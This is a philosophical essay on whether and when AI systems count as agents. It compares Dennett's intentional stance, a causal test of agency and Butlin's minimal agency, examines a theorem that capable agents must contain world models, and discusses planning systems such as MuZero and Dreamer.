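A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting what the heater will do. If it is an agent, agency doesn't require a world model, but few people would call it an agent. Fred Dretske's theory of agency excludes it because its response was not learned. Butlin notes that without this learning requirement, even the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, might count as an agent.

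The roboticist Rodney Brooks provided better examples. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot works better when it uses the world as its own model. A stored map goes out of date, but a robot can look again whenever it needs to know where a wall is. Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In one robot, the bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot held a map or predicted the result of a movement, yet it could find its way through a room where people were walking about.

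An onlooker would naturally say that this robot was trying to reach the far wall. But it can respond only to what its sensors pick up, so it could not predict that a corridor will flood this evening and take another route. A recent theorem also implies that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, so Brooks's approach may work only for a limited range of tasks. The theorem does not rule out simple agents that lack a world model.

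The best candidate for agency without a world model is a model-free learner, because its behaviour comes from its own experience and not from a designer's wiring. Butlin counts such a learner as a minimal agent but does not count an image classifier as one, although both satisfy Dretske's criteria. Dretske's own example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, a pattern of activity likewise correlates with pictures of pandas, and training links the pattern to the label "panda" for that reason. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

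The difference, for Butlin, is that only reinforcement learning takes account of what an output makes possible later. In the usual model-free method, the system corrects the stored value of an action by a fraction of this error:

error = reward + γ × (highest stored value in the next state) − (stored value of the action)

Suppose the delivery robot has to charge before it can make a long trip that earns a reward of 10. The stored values of charging and of the trip both start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and there is no discounting. On the first day, charging brings no reward and leads to a state whose best value is still 0, so the value of charging stays at 0. The trip then earns 10, and its value rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2. On the second day, charging leads to a state whose best value is now 2, so the error is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, and the value of charging rises to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The robot learns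 to charge without representing a battery, a trip or a parcel.

Butlin thinks this sensitivity to instrumental value gives the system a goal, a standard by which its behaviour as a whole can succeed or fail, whereas AlexNet has only a function. I find the contrast convincing for AlexNet, but less so for learning systems that only have to discover which of several levers gives the most reward, and whose choices never change the situation they face next. Butlin holds that such systems are not generally agents. But a system that learns to pull the better lever because it gives more reward seems at least as purposeful as a robot that learns to charge, so it is not obvious that agency should require choices that affect what the system faces next.

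### Two tests that do not look for a world model

Dennett's intentional stance is one way to identify agents without examining their insides. To take this stance towards something, one assumes that it has certain goals and the beliefs it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given both. A chess player who has never seen a chess program's code can expect it to rescue its queen, because she assumes that it wants to win and can see the threat.

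Dung uses this stance to define the lowest level of goal-directedness. A system has a goal in this sense if it aims for some state in many situations and maintains that state against disturbance. To say that it "aims for" the state means only that ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense because it does not keep seeking out any state. Dung thinks such goals do not depend on the observer, since the patterns of behaviour are really there.

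However, a thing can fit such a pattern by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same. They propose calling a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are

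going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

Now the experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, which reverses the two figures. If the mouse pursues cheese, it will start going left once it has learned of the change. The change has to last for many trials, because the mouse can't adapt to a single surprise.

The same method can separate end goals from sub-goals. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments recovers which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve. But the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out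 the cheese, the procedure will identify position as the mouse's goal.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies both tests to finished systems, leaving aside the people or training that produced them. It also applies Butlin's 2022 account of minimal agency and the criterion of acting for a reason. Kenton and colleagues discuss only two of these cases, the thermostat and the frozen policy. The other entries in their column, and several in other columns, are based on what the definitions seem to imply.

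| Case | Intentional stance | Causal test | Butlin's minimal agency | Acts for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather simulator | No | No | No | No |
| Interactive video model | No | No | No | No |
| Language model trained only on text prediction | Yes, according to Dung | Unclear | No | Doubtful |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No |
| Brooks's robot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model-free learner, still learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
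| Model-free learner, frozen after training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Planner that keeps its learned model up to date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giant lookup table that copies the planner | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first two columns differ for the thermostat and Brooks's robot because the intentional stance concerns how a system behaves now, while the causal test concerns how it would behave if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch it on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. If someone crossed the wires to the robot's motors, it would steer into the walls it now avoids.

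Kenton and colleagues add that the answer changes if one includes the designers, who would have built a different thermostat for a room with a cooler. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But almost any designed or trained system then qualifies as an agent, including pure predictors. For example, they consider a common form of reinforcement learning in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. They count the critic as an agent in its own right, since it would learn to predict differently if rewards worked differently. When the same system is described in less detail, their method finds only one agent. The broader version of the test is useful for working out what a training process is steering towards, but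 not for deciding whether the finished system is an agent.

The language model is difficult for both tests. Dung thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex one by ascribing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But a model that only continues text doesn't seek out or maintain any state, and he excluded the calculator for that reason. The result of the causal test depends largely on what counts as adapting. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, place language models at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a story about a burglar, and when we add that the door is locked, the model sends him through the window. The burglar has adapted to a change in what his actions would achieve, but the model may have done no more than continue a different text.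 The entry in the last column is "doubtful" because training on prediction might also produce some internal search, which would need separate evidence.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system that can no longer learn can be an agent. Engineers often fix a robot's policy after training. If its surroundings then change, the robot will go on making the same turns, so it generally fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test. Butlin finds their view somewhat attractive, but he thinks an action is an output with the right kind of cause, and the robot still turns left because turning left brought rewards in the past. Although Kenton and colleagues' view better explains what the robot would do next, Butlin's better explains why it does what it does. I would give more weight to the causes when asking about genuine agency, since a person too set in her ways to learn a new route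 still walks the old one on purpose.

The lookup table resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast list. Suppose a planner can receive ten different observations at each step and runs for 100 steps. A table with an entry for every complete history of observations would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if the table existed, it would do exactly what the planner does. It would even pass the causal test, because the planner detects changes in the world through its observations, and the table has entries for those observations too. A smaller table that listed only present situations would fail, like the frozen learner.

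So no behavioural test can distinguish this table from the planner. The criterion of acting for a reason can distinguish them, because the table never predicts or compares outcomes. Butlin's account also excludes the table, for the same reason it excludes a network trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner. The reinforcement learner makes a turn because of its instrumental value, but the imitator learned only to reproduce the turn.

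The copied table lacks a connection between the reasoning and the system that acts, because the planner did the reasoning. Using a table does not by itself rule out agency, since simple reinforcement learners often store their values in tables and are agents on Butlin's account. Nor does it seem to matter that the reasoning took place earlier. Someone who decides on Sunday to take the bus on any wet morning that week, and does so on Thursday without thinking again, still acts for the reason she had on Sunday. Similarly, if the planner had compiled the table for its own later use, it would be much less clear that the planner no longer acted for reasons.

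### Replacing the verdict with a profile

Such disagreements have led some researchers to stop treating agency as a yes-or-no question. Dung rates each system on his five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality), most of which have a minimal and a higher level. A chess engine, for example, is at least minimally goal-directed. ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt, whereas a program that plays a video game keeps acting by itself. That program has low efficacy, however, because it affects only a virtual world. Dung does not combine the five scores into a total, so one system may be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

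Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven capacities, which together make up a system's "agential profile":

1. representation of its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
2. goal-directedness
3. expectation, which combines the first two to give each available behaviour an expected value
4. decision-making
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
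7. autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of the capacities on this list, since it only starts a fixed response. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner may learn a map of a room and start itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to be an agent, as long as we keep their limits in view. They treat the capacities as connected, because systems that have them together can pursue a goal over time and under varying conditions.

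A profile of capacities explains why a world model is not sufficient for agency and, in the simplest cases, not necessary either. On Chai and Railton's list, a world model contributes mainly to representation and expectation. The weather simulator represents a great deal but doesn't act on any of it. Brooks's robot gets around without help even though it represents very little. The planner does well on every test in the table because forward search uses the first four capacities together. The profile also shows that someone who denies that the frozen learner is an agent may simply give more weight to continued learning than someone who accepts that it is one.

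But there is no agreed list of dimensions. MacDermott and colleagues' list includes coherence and self-preservation. They rate AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, above humans for coherence but far below them for the range of things it can do. Bengio and colleagues say that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, has no affordances. Because they call something agentic only if it has all three pillars, their definition seems to imply that this person is not agentic. Dung, however, considers her an agent who scores highly on everything but efficacy. Dung is surely right, which suggests that the power to affect the world reflects an agent's circumstances more than its agency.

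A profile also does not settle how much is enough for agency. Chai and Railton still draw a line when they report that image classifiers are not usually considered agents because they take no actions, and justifying that line requires an argument like Butlin's. One can also score a system on a capacity without deciding whether the system really has it. Dung defines minimal goal-directedness through the intentional stance, so the giant lookup table gets the same score on it as the planner. The two differ on Chai and Railton's third capacity, because the table never assigns an expected value to anything. Someone who thinks that only one of the two is a genuine agent therefore has to explain why that capacity should count for more than the others.

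## The proof that capable agents must contain a world model

Brooks's robots could cross a crowded room without a map, but they could do little else. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that if a system can succeed at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment. The result applies to systems trained by model-free methods as well as those with a built-in world model. The proof also includes a procedure for extracting the model, which involves giving the system a series of goals and recording its first action for each.

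### The setting and the assumption

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition function never changes, and the system always observes which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the system can recover from any mistake. A building where a robot could fall down a stairwell and be unable to get out would not qualify.

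The system receives goals instead of rewards. Each goal consists of sub-goals, such as being in the kitchen or pressing a certain button, which the system may have to meet immediately, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals to meet in order. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the system has to complete only one. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a robot cleaner has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two lists of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3.

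The policy is goal-conditioned, and it always gives the same action for the same goal and history. The theorem assumes that for every composite goal up to depth n,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance any policy could have

With δ = 0.1, for example, if the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this one has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. Let P stand for the true probability of some transition, P(s'|s,a), and P̂ for the estimate that the procedure extracts. The theorem then guarantees that

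|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

So the guarantee gets tighter as the system masters longer goals and as its performance approaches the best possible.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose our delivery robot uses a lift whose door opens with probability 0.3 each time the robot signals. An experimenter wants to work out this probability from the robot's behaviour alone. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash a green light and then get the door to open at most k times in ten signals, or flash a red light and then get the door to open more than k times in ten. The robot may have to travel back to the lift between signals, but there is no time limit.

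Once the robot has flashed a light, it cannot influence how often the door opens. Its chance of success therefore depends only on which light it chose and on the 0.3, and the binomial distribution gives the figures:

| k | Chance of at most k openings (green) | Chance of more than k openings (red) | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
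| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

As the experimenter raises k, an optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 3. She divides 3 by the ten signals and gets 0.3. The method works because the switch marks the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average (the number of tries times P). By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, she can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the robot.

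An imperfect robot may sometimes choose the worse light, but only when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.1, the worse light's chance must be at least nine-tenths of the better one's. At k = 2, green would need a chance of at least 0.56 but has only 0.38, so the robot must still flash red. In this example, even a robot with δ = 0.3 would have to switch at the same point.

The robot also has to choose its light before it sends any signals. If it could try the door first, it could estimate the probability that the door opens and would not need to know it in advance. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model does not help, because looking at the door does not reveal how often it will open. A system that learned quickly on arrival might be very capable in practice and still not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

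### What the guarantee leaves out

Each signal adds two sub-goals, one for sending it and one for what the door does, and the light adds another. A goal of depth 101 therefore allows 50 signals. With δ = 0.1 and a door that opens half the time, the bound is

√[ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.075

The estimate must therefore lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. This range is wider than necessary here because the formula has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ. A robot that met the assumption would have to switch at exactly 25 openings, which would give an estimate of 0.5.

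For a door that opens only once in a hundred signals, the same formula gives a guaranteed error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The chance that such a door stays shut for all 50 signals is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The robot should therefore bet on no openings, just as it should if the door were welded shut, and the experimenter's estimate would be 0 in both cases. Some other goal might reveal the difference, but the guarantee does not depend on one, so it does not require the robot to have learned that the door can open. The guaranteed error would fall to half the true probability only if the robot were competent at goals with a depth of about 880. This gap is serious because a one-in-a-hundred chance of dropping a parcel may be the most important fact about a short cut.

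### Short-sighted agents and good regulators

Richens and colleagues also prove that some competent agents need no world model. Their second theorem concerns goals that the system must achieve at the next step. A system can be optimal for all of these even though an observer could not use its choices to bound any transition probability. A robot that wants to be in the mail room one step from now only has to know that turning left is more likely to get it there than turning right. It will turn left whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

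The same weakness affects a famous forerunner of the theorem. In their "good regulator" theorem of 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. A regulator keeps some outcome steady, as a heating system does with temperature. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem more exactly, saying that an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates. Roughly, each state of the system corresponds to a state of the regulator, although several may correspond to the same one.

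Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby prove only that the regulator responds to each state in one fixed way, and then call this pattern of responses a model. The response could be the same in every state. If a greenhouse loses heat at a constant rate, a heater stuck on the right setting will keep it at a steady temperature. The heater then counts as a model of the greenhouse, although nobody could use it to predict anything about the greenhouse. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this problem with short-sighted goals, because a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires coordination over several steps.

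Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to rescue Conant and Ashby's idea in a different way in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. They accept that the observer imposes the model and that the model may be trivial. Their result therefore resembles Dennett's intentional stance and offers little support for realism about agency. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the extracted figure must match how often the door really opens, however an observer interprets the robot.

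### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices and used a simpler set of goals than the one in the proof. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

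| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition function fairly well from the more experienced agents, because doing well on average was enough in practice. In the first row, longer goals hardly help, presumably because an agent with so little experience is itself wrong about the environment.

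But all these agents were planners that learned an explicit model by exploring and used it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model that is known to be there, but it does not test the more surprising claim that a network trained without a model would contain one.

### Weaker assumptions

The original theorem applies only to a system that never chooses at random, always knows which state it is in, and is competent at every goal up to a certain depth. Later papers relax each of these conditions.

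*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to randomised policies, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that chose its light by tossing a coin would succeed half the time whatever the door did, which is always at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser. For 50 signals, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, Cifuentes's formula gives about 0.12, compared with 0.075 in the original.

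Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the system cannot fully observe its state, even if its sensors always show the same thing. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive, but because there is no time limit, a blind robot moving at random will eventually reach the lift and signal there as many times as it needs to. Only its first choice requires any knowledge, and it could achieve its goal without knowing that it had. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the system observes rather than the true state, and might fail if slowness were penalized. The goals in the proof therefore test whether a system knows certain probabilities, but hardly test whether it can navigate.

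A third result reduces the number of goals. Suppose the robot has to bet either that the door will open at the first signal or that it will stay shut for several signals in a row. If the door has a 0.3 chance of opening at each signal, it has a 0.34 chance of staying shut for three signals and a 0.24 chance of staying shut for four. An optimal robot will therefore bet that the door stays shut when the bet covers three signals, and that it opens at the first signal when the bet covers four. These two choices alone show that the probability of opening lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. Cifuentes proves that with goals of this kind, the error for deterministic policies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n (strictly, log n/n), instead of 1/√n.

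Nayebi replaces competence at every goal with average competence over a set of test goals, which is closer to what happened in the experiment. However, part of the error then comes from the average shortfall and does not shrink as the goals get longer. Nayebi also treats hidden states more naturally than Cifuentes does, by having the system bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot's camera, but going forward usually leads to the lift in one and to a locked door in the other. To bet well, the robot has to remember how it got there. Nayebi proves that a system with low average regret (falling only slightly short of the best possible result) must distinguish such histories in its memory, though it can ignore differences that the goals don't test.

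Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize the competence assumption most directly in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that if a deterministic policy looks only at the present state and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which it falls below the required standard. Small shortfalls can compound over a long goal. A robot that is 99% as reliable as the best policy on each leg of a route will complete 500 legs in a row less than 1% as often. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but we shouldn't expect one value of δ to hold for goals of every length.

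Lu and colleagues propose certifying the accuracy of a system's estimates one transition at a time. If the system performs well on goals that depend only on how often the lift door opens, then its estimate for that door is accurate, even if its estimates for the rest of the building are not. When δ is small, their guarantee is much tighter than the original one. At depth 100, they report an error bound of 0.67%, against 5.31% for the earlier theorem. But part of their bound depends on δ and not on depth. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, their bound never falls below about 0.031, so the original bound is tighter for goals deeper than about 570.

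In a test in a maze of 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were placed at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. However, certification requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm that a system knows something the examiner already knows. That is useful for an audit but less useful for discovering what an unfamiliar system believes.

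Behaviour alone can mislead an examiner about a system's world model. If a system performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a closed corridor looks sensible to anyone who assumes the corridor is open. An examiner who sees only the robot's choices, and does not know how well it is doing, cannot tell whether the model she extracts from them describes the building.

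### What kind of knowledge the model contains

The recovered model gives the probability of each outcome for each action, which is less than a full causal understanding. In a related theorem, Richens and Everitt had already proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that a system able to cope with changes in its environment, as opposed to new goals in the same environment, must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose a lamp above a lift is always lit when the motor is running. The transition function records that the two go together, but it may not show whether the lamp's circuit drives the motor or the motor lights the lamp. A robot that only has to use the lift does not need to know which, but it would need to know to predict whether the lift will still work after someone removes the lamp.

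Nayebi locates the limit in computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates predicting the result of an intervention from answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened instead. Suppose the robot's left and right turns each succeed half the time. In one building a crowd always blocks exactly one of the two corridors, and in another a fire door closes both or neither. The transition function is the same in both buildings. But if the robot turns left and fails, a right turn would have succeeded in the first building and failed in the second. An experimenter who recovered the transition function perfectly still could not tell from it which building the robot was in.

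Davoody Beni proposes that agency consists in making counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A recovered model contains enough information for this if it only requires predicting what each available action would lead to. But if it requires looking back on a failed left turn and working out whether turning right would have been better, a system could satisfy the theorem and still be unable to do it.

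### Containing a model and consulting one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it, for instance to plan. Similarly, a locksmith can work out the heights of the pins in a lock from the key that opens it. The key therefore contains accurate information about the lock, but nothing in the key reads that information when it turns.

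In the lift example, the experimenter found the figure of 0.3 by comparing the robot's responses to several goals and doing a division. On any single trip the robot has one goal and flashes one light, and the proof does not require it to predict what either light would lead to. A giant lookup table that listed the right light for every goal would yield the same estimate. Richens and colleagues add that a capable network must encode the model in its activations, the internal signals that produce each choice, because the policy is a function of them. That is true of its activations across all the goals taken together, but for any one goal they only have to carry enough information to select a light.

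A real network would probably do more than the table. Cifuentes notes that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each. A network of ordinary size that could handle them all would have to work out most of its answers, and it could do so efficiently by storing the transition probabilities and calculating from them. This makes forward search more likely but doesn't prove it. For the lift goals, a network could instead learn to flash green whenever k is 3 or more. The 3 would reflect how often the door opens, but the network would not be comparing predicted outcomes. Only experiments on the inside of a network can show which method it uses.

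The theorem also bears on the goal-conditioned network at the junction, which could pass the devaluation test without any visible step of prediction. If such a network were competent at enough multi-step goals, it would have a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because anyone with access to its policy could extract one. But Butlin's argument requires an internal model whose predictions help to produce the system's choices, and the theorem does not show that the network has one. The theorem therefore does not add any systems to the list of those that act for reasons. It does answer the objection that model-free training is bound to leave a system without the information a planner would need, since a model-free system that became general enough would have to contain that information.

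The theorem shows that competence requires a world model, not that having a world model makes a system an agent. The interactive video model, for example, predicts the results of actions but has no goals. In the theorem, "agent" just means a goal-conditioned policy, which is close to the textbook sense in which even a thermostat is an agent. By extracting a world model from a system, we learn something about the information in its policy, but the proof doesn't show that a system with that information is a genuine agent.

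If genuine agency requires being able to take on a wide range of new multi-step goals without further learning, then the theorem shows that it requires at least the information that a world model contains. The theorem does not show that every agent needs a world model. The model-free robot with its stored values of 9 and 4.8 has only one task and does not take goals as inputs, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it can still be a minimal agent on Butlin's account.

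A system can fail the test and still have a world model. A woman who has used the same lift for years may know how often the door sticks but choose the wrong light because she is bad at binomial probabilities. Richens and colleagues accept that planning errors can hide what an agent knows. They also describe a variant of the theorem for an agent that is competent according to its own world model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers that model. This variant would suit the robot that turned into a blocked corridor because its map was out of date. But it assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot show that one exists.

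Finally, the goals come from outside the system. The robot has no preference about how often the lift door opens until the experimenter gives it one, and it will pursue the opposite goal a minute later if she asks. On the standard theory of action, a reason requires a desire as well as a belief, and the theorem concerns only the information that would go into the belief. It does not settle whether a goal given as an input can function as a desire, or whether a system that accepts any goal has goals of its own.

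## Artificial systems built to plan with a learned model

In some systems, engineers decide in advance how the system will use its world model, and training supplies the model's content. Whether a system uses its model is easiest to tell in these cases. Prominent examples are MuZero, Dreamer and V-JEPA 2, which differ in what the model predicts, when the system uses it, and where the goal comes from.

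### MuZero: a search before every move

DeepMind's program MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games without knowing the rules. Like its predecessor AlphaZero, it searches ahead, but AlphaZero used a perfect simulator of the game supplied by its programmers. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns the board or recent screen images into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go from there.

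Before each move, the program uses its model to simulate lines of play. Each simulation follows a promising line until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined, then uses the estimated value of that position to update the estimates for the moves that led there. Later simulations favour the moves that have done well so far. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the program picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. The designers set the goal by scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, or by using the points in the video game.

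MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On the Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's after 20 billion frames of play. The best earlier program, which was model-free, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even at ten seconds per move, though MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, more search helped only a little, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

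MuZero seems to meet the criterion of acting for a reason, but it is less clear what its predictions are about. Training teaches the model to predict only the reward, the value and the choice of move. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to match the real position or to hold enough information to reconstruct it. This is close to the case that raised a difficulty for teleosemantics, in which training shapes a model only to predict reward. A hidden state might represent a position as one that usually leads to a win without representing any knight or pawn.

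A defender could reply that predicting the winner of a chess game many moves ahead requires a great deal of information about the pieces. If training preserved that information because it helped to predict the winner, the hidden state could have the function of carrying it. This is plausible, but whether it is true depends on what a particular trained network contains, and MuZero's scores are not enough to establish that.

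MuZero also lacks some of the flexibility of the delivery robot's planner, which only had to change one number when a parcel became worthless. If MuZero's programmers wanted it to lose at chess as quickly as possible, they would have to train it again, because its values and its favoured moves both come from training to win. A system that searches at the moment of choice may therefore still be unable to adjust at once to a new goal.

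### Dreamer: practice in an imagined world

The Dreamer programs use a world model mainly for practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, describes the third version, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially arranged sequence of lessons. Collecting one takes experienced players about 20 minutes, because they have to gather materials and make a series of tools first. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

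Its successor, Dreamer 4, had to learn the same task without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of video of paid contractors playing, along with their mouse movements and key presses. A network first learned to predict how the compressed video would continue after each action. It then learned to imitate the contractors on 20 tasks and to predict the reward for each. In the last stage, the policy practised inside the model, starting from recorded moments. It repeatedly chose an action, and the model predicted what would follow. Training made the chosen actions more likely if the imagined sequence went better than the system's own value estimate, and less likely if it went worse.

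Suppose the delivery robot learned this way and expected a reward of 7 from the junction. If it imagined turning left and reaching a parcel worth 10, it would become more likely to turn left. Dreamer 4 runs only one imagined sequence from each starting moment, so it does not compare left with right from the same spot. Dreamer 4 learns by trial and error, much as the model-free robot did, except that the trials take place in the model.

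After training, the policy chooses each mouse movement and key press without search. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but obtained a diamond in only 0.7%. Another system, a general model of images and language trained to imitate the same players, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. The researchers chose the tasks and their rewards, and during the test they used a fixed series of prompts to tell the program which task to attempt next.

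Hafner and colleagues also tried to keep the predictions independent of the goal. The current task affects the policy, but the network's connections prevent it from directly affecting the predictions. The researchers trained the predictions on ordinary stretches of play because the successful stretches they used for imitation would have made the predictions too optimistic, much like wishful thinking in a person. Dung requires that a system with beliefs keep its information separate from its motivation. By that standard, Dreamer 4 has a better claim to beliefs than MuZero, even though only MuZero searches.

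### Whether the moment of search matters

MuZero still meets the acting-for-reasons criterion more clearly than Dreamer 4, because it chooses actions using predictions it makes about its options at the time. Dreamer 4 made its predictions during training. Its policy reads internal states that the network developed for prediction, so the model is still used during play. But an engineer could remove the layer that turns those states into predicted video, and the program would play exactly as before.

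People often act without predicting anything either. A learner driver has to think about when to brake. After ten years she brakes without thinking, but she still does it to avoid hitting the car in front. If exercising a practised skill can be acting for a reason, it seems unfair to deny that Dreamer 4 acts for reasons just because its practice is over.

MuZero makes it harder to distinguish acting for a reason from acting on reflex. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still did well in Atari when it chose moves without looking ahead, which suggested that the policy had learned "to internalise the benefits of search". Training had taught the policy to copy the moves that search selected. If the program makes the same move with search on and with search off, it would be odd to say that it had a reason only in the first case, since both moves come from the same reasoning. The same is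 true of a chess master who plays a familiar move instantly in a fast game.

But what the driver knows still guides her skilled driving. If she hears on the radio that a bridge has closed, she takes another road, however often she has driven the old one. She can also start deliberating again when something unexpected happens. Dreamer 4 cannot do this, because although its world model could support a search, the finished program does not use it for one. If the makers of Minecraft changed the game so that diamonds required a different tool, the policy would probably keep making iron pickaxes until someone retrained it.

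MuZero's policy copies the results of searches that compared alternatives, so it resembles a person who has already reasoned something through and need not do so again. Dreamer 4's training instead strengthened actions whose imagined results were better than expected, which is more like practising an action mentally than working out which action to take. This training is enough for Butlin's minimal agency, but it is weaker evidence that the program acts for reasons.

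So the difference in timing seems to matter less than whether the system's present predictions can still change what it does. They can in a skilled person and in MuZero when its search is on, but not in Dreamer 4 as its makers ran it. A version of Dreamer 4 that used its policy for routine moves and searched its model when something unexpected happened would be much more like the driver.

### V-JEPA 2: planning towards a picture

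V-JEPA 2, from Meta, chooses actions by searching, and it can take a new goal without further training. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an abstract representation of the missing parts rather than the pixels. Such a representation can include the path of a moving ball without the position of every blade of grass. Because the videos did not record anyone's actions, the researchers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. This network learned to predict how the representation would change after each movement of the arm.

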